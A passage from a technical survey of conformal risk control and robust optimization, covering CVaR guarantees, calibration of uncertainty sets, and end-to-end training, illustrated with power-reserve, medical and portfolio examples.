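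A loss defined for one case also misses effects on other cases. In the X-ray experiments, the loss depends only on one patient's condition and treatment. When a policy sends 91% of patients for more tests, as one did in the previous section, the queue for the scanner could delay diagnosis for those who need it most. A certificate for an individual patient doesn't cover this delay unless the loss is redefined to include it.

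### Controlling the average loss

The problem of severity has a more direct solution. Conformal risk control extends conformal calibration from the probability of a miss to the expected size of a loss. It uses a setting λ that makes decisions riskier as it increases. For the operator, λ could be the number of megawatts she cuts from a very safe capacity. Write L_i(λ) for the loss on held-out case i and B for the largest loss that could ever occur. To keep the expected loss on a new case at or below a target τ, she picks the largest λ for which

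$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(B+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)\right)\le\tau.$$

The formula assigns the new case the largest possible loss, B. If she knew the new case's actual loss, she could substitute it for B and choose a setting λ* at least as high as her own. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss at λ* would equal the expected average loss over all n + 1 cases, which is at most τ. Her own setting is no riskier than λ*, so its expected loss is also at most τ. If the loss is 1 when the outcome lies outside the set and 0 otherwise, B is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary conformal calibration, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out.

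Suppose the operator has a guarantee that unserved demand will average at most 0.2 MW. The probability of a shortage of 20 MW or more is then at most 0.2/20, or 1%, and for 40 MW or more it is at most 0.5%. A coverage guarantee doesn't give stricter limits for larger shortages. But the 0.2 MW limit still applies to an average over contexts and calibration samples, so most of the missing power could fall on stormy days.

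The method also needs more data when B is large. With a constant B, the inequality has a solution only if n is at least B/τ − 1. If unserved demand can never exceed 60 MW, the operator needs at least 299 held-out days, even if none of them had a shortage. If it can reach 600 MW, she needs at least 2,999.

*Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (Zhou and Zhu, 2026) uses the same correction to estimate the risk of a robust policy already chosen, so that users can weigh protection against cost. With 99 held-out days, an observed average of 0.43 MW and a B of 60 MW, the paper's simplified formula gives an estimate of 1.03 MW, more than half of which comes from the one unseen day. This estimate is an upper bound only when averaged over samples. To get a bound that holds with 95% probability for the operator's own sample, the paper's theorem adds a margin of about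 9 MW. Even with 9,999 days, the margin would be 0.8 MW, about twice the quantity she is trying to measure.

The basic proof also requires losses that never decrease as λ increases. Unserved demand satisfies this, but the operator's total cost doesn't, because cutting capacity saves money at first and then leads to expensive shortages. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for a finite list of settings if the sample is large relative to the list. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that an algorithm can also control risk if it is stable, meaning roughly that its choice hardly depends on any single case. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to improve any valid version of the method, though it also assumes bounded losses.

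### Why the largest loss matters

A guarantee about the size of losses requires B, while a coverage guarantee doesn't because it counts every miss equally, however bad. Suppose an accident has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per day and causes a loss of 10 million units. There is a 99% chance that 1,000 days of data contain no such accident, yet the risk of one adds 100 units to the expected daily loss and 10,000 to the CVaR at an α of 1%. If the loss from the accident were ten times as large, both figures would rise tenfold, but data containing no accident would look the same.

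Someone has to supply the largest possible loss from outside the calibration data, perhaps from the physical limits of the network. Another option is to compress an unbounded loss into a bounded one, for example with the arctangent function. The guarantee then applies to the compressed loss, in which a catastrophe may count for little more than a serious accident.

### Controlling the worst losses

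Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extend conformal risk control to CVaR and related measures of risk. They use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula from the first section, which implies that for any fixed threshold t,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}\big(L(\lambda)\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\left[t+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\max\big(0,\ L(\lambda)-t\big)\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is a new loss that never decreases when the original loss increases. Conformal risk control can therefore keep the new loss's expected value at or below τ, which keeps the CVaR at or below τ too. The user has to choose t on separate data.

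The transformation also changes the largest possible loss from B to t + (B − t)/α. With α at 1%, the allowance for the unseen case can be almost 100 times as large. With B fixed at 60 MW, an operator who wants the worst 1% of days to average at most 10 MW of unserved demand needs at least 599 held-out days, even if none of them had a shortage.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a battery that buys and sells electricity. A neural network predicts prices for the next 24 hours, and an optimizer turns them into a trading plan. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, scales the whole plan down. The method kept the CVaR of trading losses within the limit for all nine combinations of three limits and three tail shares. With a limit of 2, the average benefit (profit minus penalties for battery wear and inflexibility) was 8.6 when the limit applied to the worst 10% of cases and 1.8 when it applied to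 the worst 1%.

Yeh and colleagues set B to 100λ because the unscaled plan never lost more than 100 in the training and validation data. But the theorem requires a limit that no future loss can exceed. A price spike larger than any in those data could cause a loss above 100λ, and a limit on tail losses is meant to guard against this kind of event. Letting B depend on λ is still useful because a battery that trades less can lose less, so the allowance for the unseen case shrinks too.

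Farzaneh and Simeone choose decisions to minimize the expected excess over a threshold, then use held-out data to check the CVaR. In a simulation of radio signals in Munich with 12,000 held-out cases, they aimed for a CVaR of at most 0.25 in the worst 20% of cases, with 95% confidence. Their method met the target in all 500 trials, whereas a VaR-based method exceeded it in 53.4% of them. The VaR-based method was not designed to meet a CVaR target, so its results show that controlling VaR doesn't necessarily control CVaR.

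In this experiment losses lie between 0 and 1 by definition, so the largest loss is known. The excess divided by α can still reach 5, so for the 30 thresholds they tried, their formula would add a safety margin of about 0.08 to the estimated CVaR, which is a third of the target even with 12,000 cases.

### The worst cases of the population or of each context

Replacing VaR with CVaR again raises the question of averaging over contexts. *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (Tao, Delage and Xu, 2025) shows that a policy with the lowest CVaR over the whole population need not have the lowest CVaR in each context. The population formula uses one threshold t for all contexts, but the best threshold usually differs between them.

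The reserve-power example shows how large the difference can be. With α at 10%, the two criteria lead to these plans:

| | Lowest CVaR over all days | Lowest CVaR in each context |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, calm days | 133 MW | 113 MW |
| Capacity, stormy days | 133 MW | 152 MW |
| CVaR over all days | 141 | 153 |
| CVaR on calm days | 133 | 114 |
| CVaR on stormy days | 216 | 158 |
| Average cost | 134 | 117 |

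Under the first plan, the worst 10% of all days are essentially the stormy days, so the population CVaR is the average cost of a stormy day. Minimizing it leads the operator to hold 133 MW in a storm, as a risk-neutral operator would. On calm days she is wasteful, because costs below the threshold of 133 don't count and anything above about 120 MW gives practically the same population CVaR.

The population criterion can still be right for a company that bears all the losses itself and worries about its worst days overall. It is harder to defend when the losses in different contexts fall on different people, such as patients.

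Taking the CVaR within each context and then the CVaR of those figures across contexts doesn't reliably solve the problem. Contexts outside the worst share don't affect the result, so a policy can be careless in them and still be optimal. Tao and colleagues recommend averaging the CVaRs of the separate contexts instead:

$$\min_{z(\cdot),\,t(\cdot)}\ \mathbb{E}\left[t(x)+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\max\big(0,\ \ell(y,z(x))-t(x)\big)\right].$$

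The threshold now depends on the context. Worse performance in any context with positive probability raises the average. Under the paper's conditions, which include a unique best decision in each context, the optimal policy therefore minimizes CVaR in almost every context. The formula uses only an average over pairs of contexts and outcomes, so estimating it from data doesn't require modelling the distribution in each context separately.

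For part of their analysis, Tao and colleagues assume that contexts and outcomes are bounded, which keeps the losses bounded too. They say this assumption can be relaxed when the policy has a finite number of parameters. Unlike the guarantees of Yeh and colleagues, this way of choosing a policy doesn't require a numerical value for the largest loss. But it doesn't give the operator a certificate, and she still needs data with enough storms to estimate the tail of their losses.

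## How much caution is too much?

Most of the remedies in the previous section make decisions more cautious, for example through a smaller α or an allowance for a loss that nobody has seen yet. Kiyani and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a decision-maker could stay safe by avoiding any action but would then have no use for the predictions. In medicine, inaction may not even be safe, because going without a useful treatment can harm the patient.

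Some of this caution is unintended. It arises because the standard methods control how often the uncertainty set contains the outcome, whereas the decision-maker cares how often her certificate holds.

### Coverage is sufficient but not necessary

A certificate can hold even when the outcome falls outside the set. In the reserve-power example, the 90% intervals gave a robustness level (the probability that the loss stays within the certificate) of 95%, because unusually low demand does not push the loss above the certificate.

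The gap grows with the number of uncertain quantities. Suppose the forecast errors are normal with covariance matrix Σ, the loss is zᵀy, and the set is an ellipsoid with radius q. The certificate is then the predicted loss plus q times √(zᵀΣz), as the second section derived. It holds when

$$\frac{z^\top (y-\hat y)}{\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma z}}\ \le\ q.$$

For a fixed decision, the left side is a single standard normal variable, however many components y has. The robustness level is therefore Φ(q), and a level of 90% requires a radius of 1.28.

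Coverage depends on a different quantity. The outcome lies in the ellipsoid when

$$(y-\hat y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\hat y)\ \le\ q^2,$$

and the left side is now a sum of d squared standard normal variables, one for each dimension. It has a chi-squared distribution, and it tends to be larger when d is larger. The radius has to grow to keep up:

| Uncertain quantities | Radius for 90% coverage | Robustness at that radius | Coverage at radius 1.28 |
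|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | 2.15 | 98.4% | 56% |
| 5 | 3.04 | 99.9% | 10% |
| 15 | 4.72 | 99.9999% | 0.0008% |

With 15 quantities, an operator who asks for 90% coverage gets a certificate that fails about once in 860,000 cases. The ellipsoid that would give her a 90% certificate contains the actual outcome only about eight times in a million, so it is useless for predicting y, but its bound on the loss still holds 90% of the time.

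*Conformal Robustness Control* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this excess. The second row matches its example of a two-asset portfolio with a target of 90%. A set with 90% coverage gives 98% robustness and a certificate of 1.93, while a set with only 56% coverage gives 90% robustness and a certificate of 1.25.

### A treatment withheld

Excess caution of this kind can change a doctor's decision. Suppose a patient's loss without treatment is known to be 50. A drug has two uncertain effects, and the patient's total loss with it is normally distributed with mean 30 and standard deviation 10. The doctor prescribes the drug only if its certificate is below 50.

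The loss from the drug is at most 43 with 90% probability, but the ellipse with 90% coverage gives a certificate of 51, so the doctor withholds the drug. This raises the patient's expected loss by 20 units, even though the drug had only a 2.3% chance of being worse than no treatment. If the hospital had recorded the same total risk as 15 separate effects, the certificate would have been 77 with no change in the patient.

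The larger radius does help against the optimizer's curse, because coverage protects every candidate decision at once. A radius of 1.28 gives a 90% bound for one decision at a time, so the bound may hold less than 90% of the time for the decision the optimizer picks. A decision-maker can keep the larger set as a precaution, or she can use past data to measure how often the certificates fail for the decisions she would choose.

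### Conformal Robustness Control

Hu and colleagues count the failures. Their method, Conformal Robustness Control, looks for the sets with the lowest average certificate, subject to the certificates holding in a share 1 − α of past cases. For ellipsoids it works as follows:

1. Train a neural network on part of the data to output the centre and shape of an ellipsoid for each context. At this stage, the network simply fits a normal distribution to the outcomes.
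2. For each case in the rest of the data, compute the robust decision and its certificate.
3. Compute the average certificate, and the share of cases in which the actual loss stayed within the certificate.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the average certificate plus λ times the gap between 1 − α and that share.
5. Raise λ if the share is below 1 − α. Lower it, though never below zero, if the share is above.
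6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the results stop improving.

Step 4 requires knowing how a small change in the network affects each quantity. Each certificate either holds or fails, so a small change usually leaves the share unchanged. Hu and colleagues replace the jump from "fails" to "holds" with a smooth curve and use existing software to differentiate through the min-max problem.

The rank argument doesn't apply to this procedure, because it fits the sets to the same cases it uses to count failures. Hu and colleagues prove instead that the shortfall in robustness shrinks as the data grow, roughly in proportion to √(d log n / n) for a model with d parameters. The constants are so large that with ten parameters and 1,500 cases, the main term of their bound is already about 0.8, so the bound offers no useful assurance for a neural network.

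An optional calibration step on held-out data therefore adjusts a single parameter that controls the size of the trained sets. As in Risk-Averse Calibration, the algorithm from the third section, this step tries each possible outcome of the new case in turn. For each one, it finds the smallest size at which the certificates hold in a share 1 − α of all cases, and keeps the outcome if its loss is within the certificate at that size. This restores a finite-sample guarantee for exchangeable data.

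Calibration gave back most of the gain in a simulated portfolio problem with two assets and a 90% target:

| Version | Average certificate | Average realized loss | Robustness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for robustness, not calibrated | 8.66 | 7.05 | 89.5% | 59.8% |
| Trained for robustness, then calibrated | 9.41 | 7.11 | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| Calibrated only | 9.58 | 7.08 | 93.5% | 93.2% |

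Once both versions are calibrated, the special training lowers the certificate by less than 2%, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.5 in these results. Hu and colleagues' theory predicts little loss from calibration if the trained sets already come close to the target, as they did here. The loss may come from rounding the outcomes to a grid or from setting aside data for calibration.

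### Results on US stocks

The main test on real data followed the design of Chenreddy and colleagues' stock experiment, with 15 stocks drawn at random from 64 and data from 2012 to 2020. The standard method was Sun and colleagues' conformal calibration for coverage, and the target was 90%. Losses are in percent per day, and a negative loss is a gain.

| Set and method | Average certificate | Average realized loss | Robustness |
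|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid, calibrated for coverage | 6.345 | −0.069 | 99.9% |
| Ellipsoid, Conformal Robustness Control | 1.028 | −0.077 | 90.8% |
| Box, calibrated for coverage | 3.794 | −0.051 | 99.9% |
| Box, Conformal Robustness Control | 1.160 | −0.055 | 90.9% |

(A baseline with end-to-end training, the subject of the next section, fell in between, with a certificate of 4.995 for ellipsoids.)

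With ellipsoids, the certificate fell by a factor of six, while the average realized loss improved by only 0.008 percentage points a day. Hu and colleagues give no standard errors for these figures, and the portfolio's daily returns probably vary by about a hundred times that amount. So nearly all the excess was in the certificate, and the portfolios performed about equally well.

The investor from the second section, who divides her money between assets A and B, is in a similar position. If her ellipse has 90% coverage, she puts 45% in A, with a predicted gain of 6.9% and a guaranteed gain of 1.7%. With a radius of 1.28, she puts 52% in A, and the predicted and guaranteed gains are 7.0% and 3.8%. The guaranteed gain more than doubles, although she moves only 7% of her money. If she had 15 assets with equal forecasts and equal, independent errors, she would divide her money evenly at any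 radius, and only the certificate would change.

The two certificates in the stock experiment aren't equally reliable, however. A bound that fails on one day in ten will be lower than one that fails on one day in a thousand. With normal outcomes, going from 90% to 99.9% robustness would by itself increase the radius from 1.28 to 3.09. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much lower the certificate could be at equal reliability, but it does show that an investor who asked for 90% robustness was given 99.9% and a correspondingly higher certificate.

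She could hardly have corrected this by choosing a larger α. When Hu and colleagues raised α from 10% to 20%, the certificate of the standard ellipsoid fell by only 2%, while the certificate from Conformal Robustness Control fell by 32%. The normal model predicts a similar contrast. In 15 dimensions, the radius for coverage falls by 7%, from 4.72 to 4.39, and the radius for robustness falls by 34%, from 1.28 to 0.84.

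These results come from the version without the final calibration step, so the finite-sample guarantee doesn't apply to them. Even so, the observed robustness was close to the target.

### When doing nothing is an option

An inflated certificate did little damage in the stock experiment because every portfolio had to be fully invested, so caution could only move money from one stock to another. But an investor who refuses any portfolio that could lose more than 2% in a day will reject the one with a 6.3% certificate and accept a very similar one with a 1.0% certificate.

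Zhao and colleagues simulated a knapsack problem in which the optimizer could leave the budget unspent. When the uncertainty set was a fixed ellipsoid that ignored the context, the optimizer bought nothing at every coverage level from 60% to 95%. Sets centred on a forecast for each case had nearly the same coverage but led to purchases worth between 1,291 and 1,311 on average, compared with 1,311 for predict-then-optimize. The value lost by requiring 95% coverage therefore ranged from almost nothing to the entire value of the purchase, depending on how the set was built.

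### How sets with 90% coverage can still be optimal

This seems to contradict Kiyani and colleagues' proof that a decision-maker who cares about VaR loses nothing by using the right sets with coverage 1 − α.

Both results are correct. In Kiyani and colleagues' proof, the best set contains exactly those outcomes for which the chosen decision's loss stays within its bound. With a linear loss and normal errors, this set is

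$$U(x)=\Big\{\,y:\ z^\top(y-\hat y)\ \le\ 1.28\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma z}\,\Big\},$$

which is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. It contains the outcome with 90% probability, and the worst-case loss of z over it is the predicted loss plus only 1.28 times √(zᵀΣz). The half-space leaves out only outcomes that would break the certificate. An ellipsoid with the same coverage also leaves out outcomes in harmless directions, including some in which the investor does unusually well. To make up for those, it has to extend further in the direction that hurts her.

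The excess therefore comes from fixing the set's shape in advance, not from the coverage requirement itself. Hu and colleagues prove that if the sets can have any shape, requiring coverage and requiring robustness lead to the same lowest average certificate. They also prove that if the sets must come from a fixed family, requiring robustness is never worse, because every set that meets the coverage requirement also meets the robustness requirement. For ellipsoids in the normal example, requiring robustness is strictly better.

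The half-space is hard to use because its boundary depends on the decision. When it is drawn for one portfolio, every other portfolio has an unlimited worst-case loss over it, so the min-max rule returns the portfolio it was drawn for. Someone has to find that portfolio first by minimizing VaR, which is generally intractable for continuous decisions. Risk-Averse Calibration avoids this difficulty by working with finite lists of outcomes and actions.

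Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated problem with two assets, where they could round the outcomes to a grid. With 11 candidate portfolios, Risk-Averse Calibration had an average certificate of 1.73 on a 2-by-2 grid and 1.58 on an 8-by-8 grid. A grid with eight levels for each of 15 stocks would have about 35 trillion cells. Conformal Robustness Control reached 1.38, using ellipsoids that contained the outcome only 36% of the time. The normal formula gives 1.38 as the lowest possible value here, so using ellipsoids lost practically nothing once they no longer had to cover 90% of outcomes.

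### What does protection cost?

Even with well-shaped sets, someone has to choose α. Operations researchers call what a decision maker gives up for protection the "price of robustness", after the title of a 2004 paper by Bertsimas and Sim. Their method lets planners limit how many uncertain quantities can take their worst values at once. For the investor with two assets, the price is the predicted gain she gives up. Without protection, she would put everything in A and expect a gain of 8%. The ellipse with 90% coverage lowers that gain by 1.1 percentage points, and the 90% certificate lowers it by 1.0.

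Zhao and colleagues derive an upper bound on a related cost, the difference between the certificate and the lowest loss anyone could have achieved in hindsight. Suppose the score is a distance from the forecast, the threshold is q, and the outcome y falls inside the set. Write z* for the best decision in hindsight, and L for the most that its loss can change per unit of distance. Any two outcomes in the set are at most 2q apart, so

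$$r(x)\ \le\ \max_{y'\in U(x)}\ell(y',z^*)\ \le\ \ell(y,z^*)+2qL.$$

Better forecasts reduce q, and a decision that reacts less to errors has a smaller L. However, the bound can be a very loose estimate of the actual cost. On a calm day in the reserve-power example, it allows a difference of 329 units (2 × 8.2 × 20), but the actual difference never exceeds about 16.

The operator would learn more from comparing several coverage levels. The table uses the separate intervals for calm and stormy days. Regret is her average cost minus the average cost of holding exactly the capacity she turns out to need.

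| Coverage | Certificate fails | Regret if a missing MW costs 20 | Regret if a missing MW costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (forecast only) | 50% | 51.9 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 25% | 23.8 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| 90% | 5% | 13.4 | 11.0 |
| 95% | 2.5% | 14.0 | 12.9 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 16.9 | 16.8 |

At a shortage price of 20, caution pays for itself up to 90% coverage. If the operator removed the excess robustness so that her certificate held only 90% of the time, her average cost would rise by about one unit, so the 95% robustness she got by accident suits her prices. At a shortage price of 2, any increase in coverage costs her money, and 90% coverage doubles her regret. Since the min-max rule doesn't take this price into account, a conventional value of α can be right for one operator and wasteful for another.

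### Reading the trade-off from data

Zhou and Zhu estimate this kind of trade-off from held-out data. They take a family of sets of increasing size and compute the robust decision for each size and each held-out case. For each size, they average the miscoverage and the regret over the held-out cases, and correct both averages upwards for the unseen case with the formula from the previous section. They plot one average against the other, and the decision-maker picks the combination she prefers from the resulting curve.

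Choosing a size by its results on the held-out cases breaks the guarantee, as choosing a score that way would, so Zhou and Zhu split those cases in two. The decision maker sees only the first half's curve when she chooses a size, and the method then recomputes that size's miscoverage and regret on the second half.

The correction for regret adds B/(n + 1), where B is the largest regret that could occur. If 60 MW were missing, the operator's regret would be 1,140 units, so with 99 held-out days the correction would add about 11 units, almost as much as the lowest regret in the table. It adds the same amount for every size, so it doesn't change which size has the lowest regret. Zhou and Zhu name the need for B as a limitation. In some of their experiments, they approximated B by the largest loss in the data, which a future loss could exceed.

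Zhou and Zhu tested the method on four simulated problems, including portfolio choice and route planning, with at most 50 held-out cases. Sizes chosen from the curve came close to the best trade-off under a preference specified in advance. Three common rules that aim for 95% coverage had low miscoverage but high regret. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the three rules don't take into account the preference used to judge them.

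Zhou and Zhu's theory assumes that a larger set never reduces the expected cost. The operator's costs violate this assumption at a shortage price of 20, because enlarging the set slightly from the bare forecast saves her money. Zhou and Zhu found similar violations in their inventory and portfolio problems. They remove the affected points from the curve, since another set size is at least as good on both measures.

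The curve measures how often the outcome falls outside the set, not how often the certificate fails. With 15 uncertain quantities, a good 90% certificate could show miscoverage of nearly 100%, and a planner would probably dismiss it. The estimate is valid for any bounded loss, so she could plot certificate failures instead.

### Starting from an acceptable loss

Many people find it easier to name a loss they can live with than a probability. Zhao and colleagues build on an older approach called robust satisficing, which starts from a target τ for the loss. The optimizer looks for the decision with the smallest k for which

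$$\ell(y,z)\ \le\ \tau + k\,s(x,y)\qquad\text{for every possible outcome } y.$$

The score is zero when the outcome equals the forecast, so the decision must meet the target in that case. Otherwise, the loss may exceed the target by at most k times the score. Zhao and colleagues call the smallest such k the decision's fragility.

When the investor with two assets uses the ellipsoidal score, a portfolio's fragility is the standard deviation of its gain. Robust satisficing then picks the portfolio with the smallest standard deviation among those whose predicted gain reaches her target, which is the classic rule of portfolio theory.

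Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each target between the two extremes has a matching radius at which conditional robust optimization leads to the same decision. For the investor, the match looks like this:

| Target gain | Share in A | Fragility | Matching radius | Coverage | Certified gain | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 45% | 2.44 | 2.17 | 91% | 1.6% | 98.5% |
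| 7.0% | 50% | 2.50 | 1.43 | 64% | 3.4% | 92% |
| 7.5% | 75% | 3.09 | 0.63 | 18% | 5.5% | 74% |

An investor who raises her target from 6.9% to 7.5% may not realize how much reliability she is giving up, but she can check using the matching radius.

Under the same theory, enlarging the radius by one unit raises the certified loss by the fragility. To find how much more coverage raises that loss, Zhao and colleagues divide the fragility by the density of the scores at the current radius, which is how quickly coverage rises as the radius grows. For the investor, going from 90% to 91% coverage lowers the certified gain by about 0.11 percentage points. Scores are sparse near 99% coverage, and at the rate there, another percentage point of coverage would lower the gain by about 0.80 percentage points. Extra coverage can therefore raise the certified loss sharply because the decision is fragile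 or because few past errors were as large as the radius, and choosing a different decision can solve only the first problem.

Held-out data can also be used to bound the chance of missing the target by more than a chosen margin. Zhao and colleagues start with the share of held-out cases in which fragility times score exceeds that margin. For 95% confidence, they add an allowance that shrinks as the number of cases grows. The allowance is 12 percentage points with 99 cases and 4 with 999, so a small sample is not enough to certify that a large miss is rare.

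A target can also be too high. The investor cannot ask for more than 8%, because no portfolio has a higher predicted gain. Zhao and colleagues' knapsack simulation used targets between 50% and 95% of the best value possible in hindsight. The method found a decision in most of the 1,000 test cases and failed noticeably often only at the highest targets.

The match between targets and coverage levels holds for convex problems in which the uncertainty affects a single objective or constraint. A hospital with separate limits on beds, staff and drugs could set a target for each, but it would also have to decide how to weigh a shortage of beds against a shortage of nurses. Its decisions then may not correspond to any single α.

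## Should the uncertainty set be trained on the quality of decisions?

Zhou and Zhu's curve helps a planner choose the size of her uncertainty sets based on the cost of the resulting decisions. Conformal Robustness Control also fits the sets' centre and shape, using the number of failed certificates. The idea of training a set on the decisions it leads to is older than both methods. In 2024, Chenreddy and Delage presented what they called the first algorithm for training context-dependent sets this way. They argued that earlier methods fit the set to the data without accounting for how the optimization will use it.

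### Training through the optimizer

The method uses ellipsoids. A neural network takes the context x and returns the ellipsoid's centre and the matrix Σ that determines its shape and size. Training repeats four steps:

1. Compute the set U(x_i) for each case i in a batch of past cases.
2. Solve the robust problem for each case, which gives a decision z_i.
3. Calculate the loss ℓ(y_i, z_i) that this decision would have had with the actual outcome, and the CVaR of these losses.
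4. Change the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the CVaR.

Finding that direction takes the chain rule. If ω stands for the network's parameters and N for the number of cases in the batch, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CVaR}}{\partial\omega}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\frac{\partial \ell(y_i,z_i)}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \omega}.$$

The weight v_i is 1/(αN) for cases in the worst α share and zero for all others. With α at 10% and a batch of 100, only ten cases affect the update.

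The last factor is the difficult one, because z_i comes from an optimizer and not from a formula. But the best decision satisfies a system of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which can be written as G(z, ω) = 0. (Here z also includes the multipliers that belong to the constraints.) If ω changes slightly, z has to change in such a way that the equations still hold:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial\omega}=-\frac{\partial G}{\partial\omega}.$$

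This is a linear system, which a computer can solve for ∂z/∂ω.

The investor from the second section shows how this works. She puts a share w in asset A, and her ellipse has radius q. Her worst-case gain is highest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

$$2-\frac{q\,(25w-9)}{\sqrt{16w^2+9(1-w)^2}}=0.$$

With q = 2, the solution is w = 0.458. Differentiating the equation gives dw/dq = −0.051, so raising the radius by 0.1 moves about 0.5% of her money out of A. Suppose on one of the worst training days A lost 10% and B gained 2%. Raising the radius by 0.1 would have reduced that day's loss by 0.06 percentage points, so this day pushes the training towards a larger radius.

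If the radius is below 0.5, she puts everything in A, and a small change in the radius doesn't change that. The derivative is then zero, so the case contributes nothing to training. Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start a power plant, always have this problem.

Solving an optimization problem for every case in every round is slow. Chenreddy and Delage stop the solver after five steps and continue from the same point in the next round. In one comparison, this cut training time from 129 minutes to 46.

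### A penalty for uneven coverage

Nothing in these steps requires the set to contain the outcome. Chenreddy and Delage therefore add a second term to the training loss. They record whether each outcome fell inside its set and fit another network, g(x), that estimates the probability of this happening in context x. The penalty is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(g(x_i)-(1-\alpha)\big)^2,$$

and the training minimizes a weighted sum of the penalty and the CVaR.

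In the reserve-power example, a single interval width covers 96% of calm days and 39% of stormy ones. If g estimates these rates correctly, the penalty is about 0.03. Using separate widths reduces the penalty to zero, although both plans have 90% marginal coverage. The impossibility theorem still applies, because g is only an estimate. If g were too simple to distinguish storms from calm weather, it would estimate 90% coverage for both, and the single width would also have a penalty of zero.

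Chenreddy and Delage's main experiment used two simulated assets and two context variables. Each of the ten simulations had 600 cases for training, 400 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The coverage target was 90%, and α for the CVaR was 10%.

| Ellipsoid | CVaR | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, same shape in every context | 1.58 | 91% |
| Conformal, shape adapted to the context | 1.69 | 91% |
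| Fitted normal distribution | 1.64 | 85% |
| Trained on decisions only | 1.03 | 23% |
| Trained on decisions and coverage | 1.08 | 92% |

The combined loss lowered the CVaR by about a third compared with the best conformal ellipsoid. The gap between the combined version and the one trained only on decisions is smaller than the margins of error (0.10 and 0.13). In a test with 15 US stocks at a time, both trained versions again had lower CVaR than the other methods in 2017, 2018 and 2019. With a 90% coverage target, the decision-only sets covered 28% to 32% of outcomes, and the combined sets covered 88% to 93%.

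### Many sets, one decision

The 23% figure shows that a set can lead to low tail losses even if it usually misses the outcome. The 92% figure shows that, in this problem, high coverage hardly interfered with keeping those losses low. Both results make sense because many different sets lead to the same decision.

Suppose someone adds 20 percentage points to both of the investor's forecasts and leaves the size and shape of her ellipse alone. Every portfolio now looks 20 points better, so her choice doesn't change. The shifted ellipse almost never contains the actual returns, but it leads to the same realized losses, so training on decisions alone can't distinguish the two ellipses. Adding a coverage penalty selects the accurate one without making her decisions worse.

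The certificates differ greatly, however. The investor's 90% ellipse guaranteed a gain of 1.7%, while the shifted one would "guarantee" 21.7%. A set trained only on decision quality can therefore produce good decisions but a worthless certificate. For the safety argument, this is a strong reason to keep coverage or to calibrate the certificate directly.

Chenreddy and Delage give a different reason. Research on "algorithm aversion" finds that many decision-makers are reluctant to follow algorithms, and they might refuse a decision justified by a set that rarely contains the truth. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it on decision-makers. A record of how often past certificates held might reassure them just as well.

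### Doubts about the 2024 experiment

The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The paper's formula for the worst case over an ellipsoid has Σ⁻¹ under the square root instead of Σ, which makes the penalty smaller for more volatile assets. If the experiments used this formula, a trained network could compensate by returning a different matrix but the conformal ellipsoids could not, so the comparison would favour training.

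It is unclear whether the experiments used this formula, because Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty*, report substantial inconsistencies between the paper's equations and its code. They also note that the coverage penalty, as printed, has a derivative of zero with probability one. Hu and colleagues had to solve the same problem for their count of failed certificates.

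The 92% coverage is still a measured result, but the penalty may not have produced it. The code may have smoothed the jump between inside and outside, as Hu and colleagues' method does for certificates. The coverage could also come from how Chenreddy and Delage chose the final network. They saved a version after each round of training and, among those that met the coverage requirement, kept the one with the lowest CVaR.

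### Calibration inside the training loop

Yeh and colleagues, some of whom later developed the conformal risk training described in the fifth section, wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on a penalty. They train for the lowest average loss, not the lowest CVaR, and randomly split every batch of 256 cases into two parts:

1. With the current network, compute the scores of the cases in one part and take the conformal threshold q from them.
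2. Use q to build the sets for the cases in the other part, and solve their robust problems.
3. Calculate the realized losses, and update the network using derivatives that include its effect on q.

The threshold q is the score of the case in position k of the sorted list, so unless two scores are tied, the derivative of q is the derivative of that case's score. An earlier method for training through conformal prediction replaced the sorting with a smooth approximation, which takes more computation.

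After training, Yeh and colleagues fix the network and compute a new threshold on held-out data. The finite-sample guarantee comes entirely from this last step, through the rank argument, and it holds even if the training went badly. Calibration during training lets the network learn with sets of roughly the size they will have in use. Without it, the network might learn a small set that leads to good decisions, and the final calibration might then have to enlarge that set so much that the decisions change.

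The method works with boxes, ellipsoids and a more flexible shape, for which a neural network computes the score itself. Certain weights in the network cannot be negative, which makes the score a convex function of the outcome, so the set of outcomes below any threshold is also convex. If the loss is linear in the outcome, the search for the worst outcome becomes a linear program with the standard activation function that Yeh and colleagues use. Its dual can be merged with the choice of decision, as in Chen and colleagues' method for polyhedra.

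### Results for a battery and a portfolio

For the battery problem from the fifth section, Yeh and colleagues used six years of prices from PJM, a large US electricity market, and repeated the experiment ten times. The comparison methods fitted their uncertainty sets to the data and then calibrated them. End-to-end training had a lower average loss than these methods for all three set shapes and all four coverage targets, which ranged from 80% to 99%. It also did better on VaR and CVaR, and its coverage stayed close to the target.

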